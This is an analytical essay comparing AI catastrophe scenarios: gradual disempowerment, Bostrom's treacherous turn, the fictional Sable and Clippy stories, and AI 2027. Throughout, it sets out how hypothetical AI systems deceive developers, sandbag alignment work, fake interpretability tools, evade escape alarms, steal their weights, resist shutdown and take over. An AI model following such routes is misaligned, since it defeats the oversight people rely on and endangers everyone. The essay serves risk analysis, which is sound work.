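The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to sustain them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear too. AI that can create, select and spread cultural material removes that limit. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Sydney persisted largely because machines reproduce it easily. Even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, readily produces similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

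*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and makes culture the starting point. People form their values through culture and use them to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture would produce bad politics, bad regulation and faster adoption of AI. The paper claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites a 2014 work for this, which is too early to cover most of the period in question.

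How much access the process requires depends on where it starts. If it starts with jobs and taxes, AI has to be doing a large share of a country's work before much happens, but if it starts with culture, general release of a popular chatbot (level 4 on the scale of access) might be enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests an intermediate step. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If the people using assistants win because they are faster, but their work fits human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even though a person still approves all of it.

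### A harm with no moment of betrayal

In a takeover story, a hostile system eventually exploits the wide access it has been given. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, deployment itself causes the harm, which depends on how many roles people have handed over to AI in total. The systems may never acquire adverse aims, and no single system becomes able to do great harm. The paper is therefore the purest access-first account, and evaluators who tested each model for deception or dangerous skills could pass all of them without detecting the problem.

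Only the point of no return remains, and it is hard to locate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. A country that has automated 95% of its economy but could still vote to undo this meets at most the first condition. Both conditions are met if a country still holds elections but the winners can change nothing and people have no other way to regain influence. The paper therefore separates a 0-to-1 measure of people's current influence from an estimate of whether they would lose it permanently. Labour's share of GDP might help measure current influence but would be much less useful for estimating permanent loss.

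### Kasirzadeh's chain of smaller failures

Kasirzadeh's accumulative type of risk also requires no power-seeking AI, but it ends in a sudden collapse. Many AI systems cause local damage that spreads along particular connections between the economy, politics and the military, whereas her decisive type has a single superintelligent cause. Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next, until an event that a healthier society might have survived causes a collapse from which there is no recovery.

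Her example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants are everywhere and refrigerators exchange data. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would fund it. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible.

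An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised. Riots break out among people who no longer know what to believe, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Nearly every step in this scenario depends on AI being in wide use, though none requires a superintelligence.

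The two scenarios would look very different to someone living through them. Kasirzadeh's society fails because its systems stop working, so blackouts and bank failures would be warning signs. Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that no longer serve people but may still work very well, with excellent growth and low crime.

The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is her claim that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic strongly supports the idea that a local crisis can spread everywhere within months, but most economies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that the world can't recover.

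### The reversal test in two versions

Reversing the order in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires capable systems to exist before they have wide access. The outcome then depends on whether their developers withhold them or release them all at once. The table applies both cases to the paper's six claims.

| Claim | Systems withheld | Systems released all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions now serve people fairly well | Holds | Holds at the start |
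| They do so partly because they need people | Holds | Holds at the start |
| If they need people less, people lose influence | Still true, but nothing sets it off | Holds, and takes effect quickly |
| AI follows bad incentives more effectively | Never comes into play | Holds |
| Losses in one area worsen the others | The links exist but have little to transmit | Holds for money and politics, while culture may lag |
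| People end up disempowered | Does not follow | May follow, against more resistance |

Withholding AI systems from deployment prevents nearly all gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a sequence in which AI with general capabilities is the hazard, the displacement of human labour is the event, and loss of autonomy is the consequence. A model kept in a laboratory doesn't displace labour, so the sequence stops at the hazard, whereas in capability-first scenarios that same model would be the main threat.

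Expectations about AI could start a small part of this process even if no model is released. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill and firms stop teaching it because they expect AI to take over. If a developer announced a model that could do most legal work but did not release it, some students would still avoid law school. A developer could also displace workers at other firms by using an unreleased model to undercut those firms.

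Sudden release speeds up the process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same gradual loss of influence through small decisions that seem sensible, but adds that waves of automation "may strike entire sectors at once". Even steady automation could cause incomes to fall abruptly. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so workers might do very well for some years just before they lose their bargaining power.

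If the scenario were compressed into a sudden release, money would move quickly from workers to AI-run firms, but other parts of it would still take time. A year after the release, many people would still know how to do their old jobs. Officers and judges would mostly be human, and people could still understand the law. Voters would remember how things worked before and would have an obvious event to be angry about. But societies slowly develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies" to new dangers such as online radicalisation, and a sudden release would leave no time for that.

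The main mechanism doesn't depend on gradualness. Institutions that stop needing people lose a reason to serve them, whether this takes four years or 40. Kulveit and colleagues say that even incremental progress is enough, so their argument holds if sceptics are right about a slow pace, but doesn't require one. They do need gradualness to explain why nobody stops the process. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on it more, because her disruptions have to accumulate. If they all arrived in one month, the result could be just as bad, but it would look much more like the decisive type.

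### Whether everyone loses, or only most people

The online post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes the most detailed objection to the economic argument. It contends that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans with extreme power. If wages vanish, income goes to the people who own capital. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas sell.

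According to the post, it is especially hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control. There may be only dozens of them, and they have strong reasons to cooperate. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it what is about to happen and get a truthful answer. The post's guess is that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

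This disagreement makes less difference to most people than it seems to. Even according to the post, states would lose their incentive to look after citizens whose work has no value. An unemployed claims handler might not care much whether a few executives or nobody holds the remaining power. The distinction matters more for policy, because institutions can change course only if executives still control them.

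Kulveit and colleagues offer some evidence that ownership isn't enough to keep power. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Formal authority can also outlast real authority, as it has for the British monarch. But in both cases the power went to other people, and in the monarch's case it took a civil war and a deposition, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

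In a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial ethical standpoint, since people generally don't regret the decline of the aristocracy. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that any loss of relative power is a catastrophe, but it is a weaker response to concerns about absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats' descendants could still afford food.

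The case for total disempowerment is stronger if AI is slightly misaligned, so that it flatters users and plays down distant risks but never seeks power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes such a world, with around 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting the models. Customers prefer assistants that reassure them. People who insist on the truth deploy less AI and fall behind, while others adopt beliefs that justify handing more over to AI. But mild misalignment would probably not last, according to the post, because millions of fast AI workers would have years to fix it. If those workers were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the scenario would become an ordinary takeover story.

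In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agrees that other disasters could come sooner and be more dramatic. He still considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem, because it would threaten even a world that had survived those disasters, and he knows of no good solution.

### Whether people would notice and correct it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out the strong reactions people have often had to technologies that threatened their livelihoods. He objects that they include feedback that makes the damage worse but none that limits it. In his view, they also portray the public as passive and assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

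Jedlička expects conflict instead. People whose living depends on AI could form a bloc to defend it, while those who have lost work or autonomy organise against it. He points to the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to recent hunger strikes, sabotage of training data and the 2023 writers' strike in the United States. He also argues that the expectation of overwhelming AI could provoke upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that makes it fail. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that redirects or even prevents the expected technical breakthrough.

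This would change the first version of the reversal test, because public alarm about systems developers were withholding might determine whether anyone ever released them.

The charge of passivity is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and their point about shifted burdens is about attempts at correction that backfire. They also consider countries that refuse to automate, and fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose citizens have the least influence. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people protest and riot, but this only makes matters worse. Jedlička is right that neither account follows a political struggle from start to finish or allows that the public might win. But he concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

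*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that noticing the loss of influence may not be enough, because people also lose the means to correct it. Strikes work only if employers need workers. Revolutions have usually depended on soldiers hesitating to fire, and a state with automated surveillance might stop a protest before it began. Regulation requires politicians who fear voters more than they fear the firms that fund the budget. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people might not revolt, because the automated economy at first improves their lives and resistance seems pointless. It argues that by the time the pattern is obvious, shutting the systems down would cause immediate economic collapse.

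Jedlička's own examples fit this reply fairly well. The Luddites noticed what was happening to them, but he notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts that only people could write well enough. The same strike against a studio with good AI writers would achieve much less.

Yet the erosion takes time, and people keep most of their leverage while it is under way. A government that still relies on income tax has a strong reason to respond to a million newly unemployed taxpayers. Correction could fail if the evidence stays ambiguous until people have lost their leverage, and neither side has shown whether the evidence would stay unclear for that long. This is more likely in relative disempowerment, where prosperity keeps the usual statistics looking good, and less likely if mass unemployment comes suddenly.

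*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that most work on the problem can wait because the process would be slow, and once it begins people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. This is reasonable for research that can't be done usefully with today's knowledge, but risky for laws and taxes, because passing them depends on the political influence that people would be losing in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could start collecting these figures now, while politicians would still lose votes over a bad result.

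## Scenarios in which a confined system becomes dangerous first

Confining AI to the laboratory would prevent most gradual disempowerment, but capability-first scenarios begin while the system is still confined. In these scenarios, a system that plans well enough can gain access for itself, even if it starts with none. Training alone might give it that planning ability before it has any customers. Rules about where companies may deploy AI don't cover a model at that stage, and they won't constrain one that escapes.

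### Bostrom's four phases

The best-known scenario of this kind is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises it in four phases.

In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps more and more with its own improvement. It has access to its programmers, its own code and the computers it runs on, which is the access of a research project (level 1 or 2 on the scale).

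Recursive self-improvement begins when the system contributes more to its own progress than the researchers do. Each improvement helps it find the next, which leads to an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on Bostrom's chapter, quotes his description of the system at the end of this phase as "strongly superintelligent". The system's access to the outside world need not change during this phase, because self-improvement requires only code and computing power.

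During covert preparation, the system makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control, unless its developers trust it enough to connect it to the world themselves. The scenario is capability-first either way, since the intelligence explosion comes before outside access. In the last phase, overt implementation, the system carries out its plan openly and may begin by killing people to remove opposition. By then it has the equivalent of level 5 access.

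In Bostrom's scenario, a weak AI cooperates, more convincingly as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to attack. He calls this change a treacherous turn.

He also lists six "superpowers" that would help a system take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. A system might start with one and use it to build the others. But a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This definition makes the last two phases easy to believe, because a system that hacks better than all the world's defenders together will probably get out of a laboratory. It is more doubtful whether self-improvement inside one project could produce such a lead before anyone stopped it or caught up.

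Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because they have a slightly wider set of mental abilities. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He asks what would follow if a supercomputer were to people as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the reading group suggested that people owe their power mainly to storing and sharing knowledge. If so, a highly intelligent system confined on its own is less dangerous, although a model trained on much of what people have written starts with a large share of that knowledge.

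Bostrom also thinks that a "wise singleton", which is patient, internally coordinated and free of opponents, could take over much of the accessible universe with only modest abilities, and that human intelligence would be enough. This is not evidence that a confined AI could take over, because a confined AI has opponents who control its power supply.

### Sable and the company that releases it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in lists of numbers instead of words.

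According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic tests Sable by having it work on a set of hard mathematical problems overnight, using 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours. By the book's estimate, a person would need 14,000 years to think as many thoughts, even if each were worth only one word.

Galvanic gives Sable no direct internet access, and *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's companion website, mentions other precautions, including AI supervisors and honeypots (traps that tempt a system to misbehave). AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages in which Galvanic has also trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen clever tricks that worked on earlier models. But only about 13,000 of Sable's parallel lines of thought work on the mathematics, while the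 rest gather knowledge and refine its ways of thinking. After an hour, Sable is reasoning in what amounts to a new language, and the alarm that should detect thoughts of escape doesn't go off.

Sable then recognises that it could accomplish more without its constraints. Earlier training had reinforced its tendencies to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently, so its underlying aims predate the test, but it decides to act against Galvanic that night. The aims and the decision both arise at level 1.

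Sable stays confined during the test. Galvanic will train it further on the answers it produces, so while solving problems it repeats certain thoughts to plant them in future copies. It proves a few modest theorems but avoids attention by leaving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem, unsolved. The next morning the engineers, pleased with the results, train Sable on them, which reinforces the planted thoughts along with the mathematics. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

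Much of the plot depends on that release. The planted thoughts take effect when large companies run Sable on their networks. The copies begin to coordinate, steal Sable's weights (the numbers that define the model) from Galvanic, and obtain 2,000 GPUs where a copy can run unmonitored. They then break into Galvanic and replace the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with a version that Sable designed. Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, which lets Sable study and influence people everywhere.

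For months, Sable quietly gathers money and helpers and sabotages rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic. People devote every GPU in the world to Sable-mini because it can design individual treatments, and robots replace the workers who die.

People therefore give Sable access to corporate networks, the public and eventually the world's computers without knowing what it is. Most of this fits the route described earlier in which people grant wide access, so Sable's story is closer to *AI 2027* than to Bostrom's scenario. The capability-first part is the overnight run, which ensures that the product is already hostile when Galvanic releases it. The story might still work without customers, since Galvanic's own staff would presumably run the retrained model close to the weights it would try to steal, but Yudkowsky and Soares would need another source of helpers and money.

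Sable also goes through Bostrom's phases in a different order. After its escape it tries to improve itself, but finds that further training would change its goals. It doesn't understand its own workings well enough to rewrite itself safely and become superintelligent until three years after leaving the laboratory. It has to prepare and attack while much weaker than Bostrom's AI, so it needs more help from people.

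Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, taking it almost directly from the overnight test to superintelligence. That version would have been purely capability-first, but readers would have had far fewer steps to examine.

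AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video with a version of Sable closer to current models. This Sable reasons in text, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. The changes support the claim that takeover doesn't require a major breakthrough in design. They also remove the new language that defeated Galvanic's alarm, so the retelling needs another reason for the developer not to notice Sable's plot.

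### A training run connected to the internet

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) depends much less on anyone's decision to release a product. A researcher starts a routine experiment, HQU, because a reviewer has asked for more data, then goes out to bars. HQU trains a population of AI agents on games, programming and websites. That night, it arrives at the idea that it is an agent in a world and that its reward comes from software it might be able to control.

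HQU's training data includes an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns on people to make paperclips. HQU notices that Clippy's history resembles its own and estimates about a 0.001% chance that it is Clippy. Clippy could gain so much reward by seizing the computers that even this chance begins to influence HQU's choices. HQU then treats its own Clippy-like behaviour as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability keeps rising.

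HQU is at level 1, since it is an unfinished experiment with no users. But it has live internet access, because the company wants agents that can handle real websites and because nothing very bad has happened with earlier models. During a training task, HQU breaks into a badly built site and copies itself to an outside computer while the researcher is asleep, and the alarms fail.

The escaped system, which Branwen now calls Clippy, doesn't know whether anyone has noticed its escape. Hiding for years or decades would improve its chances if nobody has, but otherwise its only copy could be deleted by morning, so it acts fast. Over the next few days it steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and spreads to about a billion devices. A heavily supervised government AI eventually recommends an immediate shutdown, but the managers who read its advice lack the authority to order one and start a second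 run to check for a false alarm. Hijacked drones disable the government system before anyone takes further action. The covert preparation phase that Bostrom describes lasts less than a week in this story.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence* that, other things being equal, a superintelligence would prefer a faster plan because it leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues for patience, since a machine that doesn't age can plan over spans that people hardly consider. Waiting makes sense for a system with secure copies and no serious rivals. It is a poor choice for Clippy on its first night, and risky for Sable, whose main worry after some months is that another company will build a competitor.

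### Why access looks obtainable

Part of the argument is that ordinary security is weak. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls because the telephone network is easy to hack, and that regulators have struggled to fix this. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they recall that people once assured them nobody would be foolish enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident at least shows that a test can affect the world outside it.

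A confined system can also get out through people, because it can pay them to do most physical tasks. Sable's copies get remote freelance work by using generated video in interviews, and they acquire an isolated barn full of robots through a human intermediary. Branwen's Clippy uses fake video calls to persuade cloud companies to raise its spending limits. Neither system needs its helpers to know they are working for an AI.

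Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on routes that defenders haven't thought of. They argue that a superintelligence can do harm through any channel that lets it do good. In their scenario, Galvanic wants theorems from Sable and plans to train on whatever produces them, so Sable's answers become a way to influence the next model. A developer could close that route by discarding the results, but then it would have little reason to run the system.

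A narrow channel can still make harm much harder, and critics argue that a confined planner would lack the practical knowledge to exploit it. Having many escape routes also helps the system less if they share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has five routes and each would work 20% of the time. If they succeed or fail independently, at least one works about 67% of the time. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same alarm staying silent, the chance remains 20%. A failed attempt may also lead the developer to close the other routes.

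### From confinement to influence

Bostrom's phases, at least in summary, give the fewest details about this step. His list of superpowers includes social manipulation and hacking, and a system that has them uses whichever it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe carefully how Sable influences its own training, but they list several ways its weights could be stolen, including corporate spies and data hidden in legitimate file transfers, without choosing one. Branwen specifies a break-in, a theft and the day of the week for each, which also gives readers the most to object to.

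The access levels are again inferences from the plots. Where people never granted the access, the table says how the system obtained it.

| Story | Access when aims go wrong | Access when great harm becomes possible | Access at the point of no return | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four phases | Levels 1–2, with no exact date | Levels 1–2, after the intelligence explosion | Probably gained during covert preparation | One project's AI can improve itself until it outmatches everyone else combined |
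| Sable | Level 1, without direct internet access | Levels 3–4, after Galvanic's releases | Probably level 4, plus stolen computers | Training reinforces the planted thoughts as intended, and nobody notices the copies coordinating |
| Branwen's Clippy | Level 1, with live internet access | Stolen, within days of the escape | Stolen, once it has spread to about a billion devices | A small, lucky run makes a huge leap, and almost every break-in works |

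Branwen attributes the leap partly to luck. That helps explain why slightly weaker systems hadn't already tried the same thing, but it also makes his particular route less likely.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than the details of the story, and that Sable follows one of many routes to the same end. This is a fair answer to someone who objects only to the stolen file, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that a laboratory system could gain such abilities unnoticed, because most of the other routes would also require that.

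### What changes if access comes first

If a system as capable as Sable already worked in hospitals, banks and ministries, it could skip several steps in these stories, such as stealing money, looking for helpers and smuggling itself into a public product. It would spend less time preparing in secret and would know much more about its opponents. Clippy hurries because it can't tell whether anyone has noticed its escape, but an AI that handled the company's email might find out by reading it.

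In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a scenario in which deployment comes first. AI gradually spreads through the economy, often pursuing ends that nobody quite intended, and people manage with patches and workarounds. Then, on an ordinary day, the systems become able to cut humanity out if they coordinate. This scenario is close to part 2 of *What failure looks like*, and it shows that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their conclusion depends on the order of events.

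The reversal, however, takes away surprise, because some weaker versions would have schemed badly enough to get caught. Whether this would help depends on another claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that failures before and after the critical point differ in kind. Before that point, a system that turns on its developer loses, and the developer can study what went wrong and try again, but after it the system wins. Developers can therefore test their safety methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, yet need those methods to work on systems strong enough to do so.

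In both stories, people rely on lessons from earlier AI systems that do not hold for the new one. Galvanic's tricks had worked on every earlier model. In Branwen's story, people responded to an accident with a previous AI by watching for large training runs. Companies must report any run above a threshold, which is set below the amount of computing the accident is thought to have required. HQU's run is small enough to escape the rule.

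The claim is nearly true by definition about the stakes, since nobody gets another attempt after a successful takeover, but it is less convincing about the evidence available beforehand. Good behaviour from a weak system reveals little, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would also behave well. Bad behaviour is much more informative, and a system with millions of users has far more occasions to show it than Sable has in one night.

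Yudkowsky and Soares rely on evidence of this sort themselves. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they call Galvanic's carelessness one of the weakest points in the story and agree that a sufficiently paranoid company would see the warning signs and shut Sable down. They place the point of no return, "in a sense", at the moment when Galvanic continues despite the signs, although people could still switch Sable off then. They warn against trying one clever fix after another until the signs stop appearing, because the cause may remain after the signs disappear.

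Early failures can therefore give people a reason to stop, even if no one can prove that a repair will hold in a much stronger system. The access-first order keeps this part of its benefit only if someone acts on the evidence, and Christiano's stories suggest that people are less likely to act after a long run of successful patches.

A system with wide access needs less skill to take over, so wide deployment also means that systems reach the critical point sooner. People can observe weaker systems for longer, but they have a smaller margin of safety.

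The size of each step in capability also matters. If every new model is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on the old one remain a reasonable guide to the new one, though some model must still be the first that could take over, and developers may not know which. Sable outgrows its tests in about an hour one night, while nobody is watching. If its reasoning had changed over several months while thousands of customers used it, the alarms might have failed one at a time, and an engineer might have noticed the first failure.

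## AI 2027: danger inside the developer, then access granted

In *AI 2027*, the staff of an AI company notice that their most capable system is working against them. They warn their managers, a newspaper publishes the warning, and a committee votes to keep using the system anyway. Within about a year, the system's successor is advising the cabinet, serving the public and helping to run the arms industry.

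Five authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar but shorter forecast in 2021. Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it more readable. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

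AI 2027 is meant to predict events, not to recommend a course of action. Its "race" ending was written first and follows what seemed most plausible at each step. The "slowdown" ending, written afterward, branches off at the committee's vote and gives a best guess at how people could still keep control from such a bad position. The race ending is therefore the one to read as the forecast.

### From Agent-1 to the killing

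The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, so it has a strong reason to use its best models itself instead of selling them. The access levels are again inferred from the plot.

| Date | System or event | Capability | Aims | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Good at coding and hacking, poor at long tasks | Often flatters users, and lies in a few staged tests | Level 4 |
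| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Close to the best human research engineers; might survive and copy itself outside the company | Mostly aligned | Level 2; a few dozen officials know what it can do |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Better than the best human coders; 200,000 copies | Misaligned, but not scheming | Level 2; close allies get limited access in August |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | Weaker than Agent-3, but better than a typical OpenBrain employee | Not described separately | Level 4 |
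| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any human at AI research; 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | Adversarial | Level 2, including the company's cybersecurity |
| October 2027 | Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | | | Level 2 continues |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Far beyond the best human AI researchers, and quick to learn other fields | Built to serve Agent-4 | Level 2, with growing autonomy |
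| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Much better at politics than any human | Unchanged | Level 3: cabinet members, leading members of Congress, military leaders |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 | Far beyond human geniuses in every field | Unchanged | Level 4, then level 5 in the armed forces and special economic zones |
| End of 2028 | Factories in the zones make a million robots a month | | | Level 5 |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart | Has no rival | Serves both predecessors | Level 5 |
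| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone | | | Level 5 |

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and becomes misaligned during training. OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow area where answers can be checked, the training can't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. The Agent-4 copies collectively develop the goals of continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. They hardly care about people, although AI 2027 also says it is quite plausible that such a system would care to some extent.

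The first evidence against Agent-4 comes when researchers add random noise to copies of it and the copies get better at some alignment work, as if they had been using part of their ability to do it badly. Probes that roughly read the system's thoughts also detect deception and takeover when it has no reason to think about them. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on whether to suspend Agent-4.

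After the vote in the race ending, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then manages what the committee sees. It builds a tool for reading AI thoughts that gives correct results in every test but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. OpenBrain lets Agent-5 work on power plants, new products, lobbying and cyberattacks on China. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the President refuses because America is winning.

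The public gets Agent-5 in mid-2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would refuse malicious requests. AI 2027 says in a note that this argument is true, but the safety case covers only misuse by customers, not Agent-5's own goals. Agent-5 also persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the equivalent argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives most rules.

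By the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their rival AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of the two systems it replaces. Consensus-1 waits until the robot economy needs the land people live on, then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities.

### When people lose control

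Agent-4's aims become adverse at level 2, in September 2027, when it has no customers. The point at which the danger becomes great is less clear. The October news story reports that Agent-4 has extreme bioweapons and persuasion abilities. By December, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, although people could probably still switch it off.

*AI 2027* explicitly places the point of no return in December 2027, "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of control. Agent-5 is then at level 3. General release is still about six months away, and the factories don't reach a million robots a month until a year later. The scenario follows the staged order, and access for a small number of well-placed users is enough for humans to lose control.

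The December date is open to question, though, because people still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical power at that point, as AI 2027 acknowledges in a note. They lose control in the sense that those who could stop Agent-5 no longer have any reason to try. If an engineer discovered the fake thought-reading tool in February 2028 and officials believed her, they might still be able to cut the power. It becomes common knowledge only in 2029 that the machines would win an open fight. A reader who takes "point of no return" to mean that stopping the machines is physically impossible would choose that year, and would then have to treat the public release and the robot factories as much more important to the outcome.

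Weaker models are in general use throughout the story. By July 2027, 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. These models help Agent-5 mainly by being harmless, because people who remember failed predictions of AI-assisted bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes ignore the few who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power.

### Why neither system makes an early move

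Agent-4 monitors OpenBrain's network and constantly searches it for weaknesses, so it is very well placed to escape. AI 2027 has it stay, and says in a note that escape is possible but that the drawbacks for the AI, such as people eventually noticing, would probably outweigh the benefits. As long as Agent-4 seems aligned, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design the next system. HQU, the experiment that becomes Clippy in Branwen's story, had no comparable prospects inside its company.

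The note also lists reasons this might be wrong. Agent-4 might find it hard to make a successor share its aims. Being caught might do it little harm, because a company in a race could respond with a hasty and ineffective fix. Copies outside the datacentre could act faster, without needing anyone's approval.

Waiting makes sense for Agent-4 only if OpenBrain is likely to keep trusting it. The vote to continue using it is 6–4, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. If Agent-4 had expected that, it might have tried to escape in September, which would have made the scenario capability-first. The order of events therefore depends partly on what a hostile system expects people to do.

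Agent-5 faces a different choice in December, because by then it might win an open coup. But people might switch it off first, and it cares much more about reliability than speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that it would lose only a tiny part of the reachable universe by starting to colonise space a few years late, while a failed coup could stop it permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer a fast plan, other things being equal, because less can go wrong. That argument doesn't hold for Agent-5, because it controls most of the evidence that could expose it and becomes more secure each month.

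Waiting gives a competitor time to catch up. In 2028 the Chinese system DeepCent-2 realises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against humans, so Agent-5 has to share its victory. If DeepCent-2 had instead warned the Chinese government, and the government had believed it, waiting could have been a serious mistake.

### The political skill of a typical lobbyist

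In AI 2027, Agent-5 engages in ordinary office politics and lobbying. The scenario deliberately leaves out an AI that can talk anyone into anything, and notes that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that he and his co-authors weakly predicted superhuman persuasion, but that assuming it impossible wouldn't change the scenario much. If that is right, people give Agent-5 access mostly for reasons that would exist without superhuman persuasion. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, China is close behind, and those who use Agent-5 don't want to give it up. A summary on the *AI 2027* website says that getting the AI widely deployed isn't very difficult, because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

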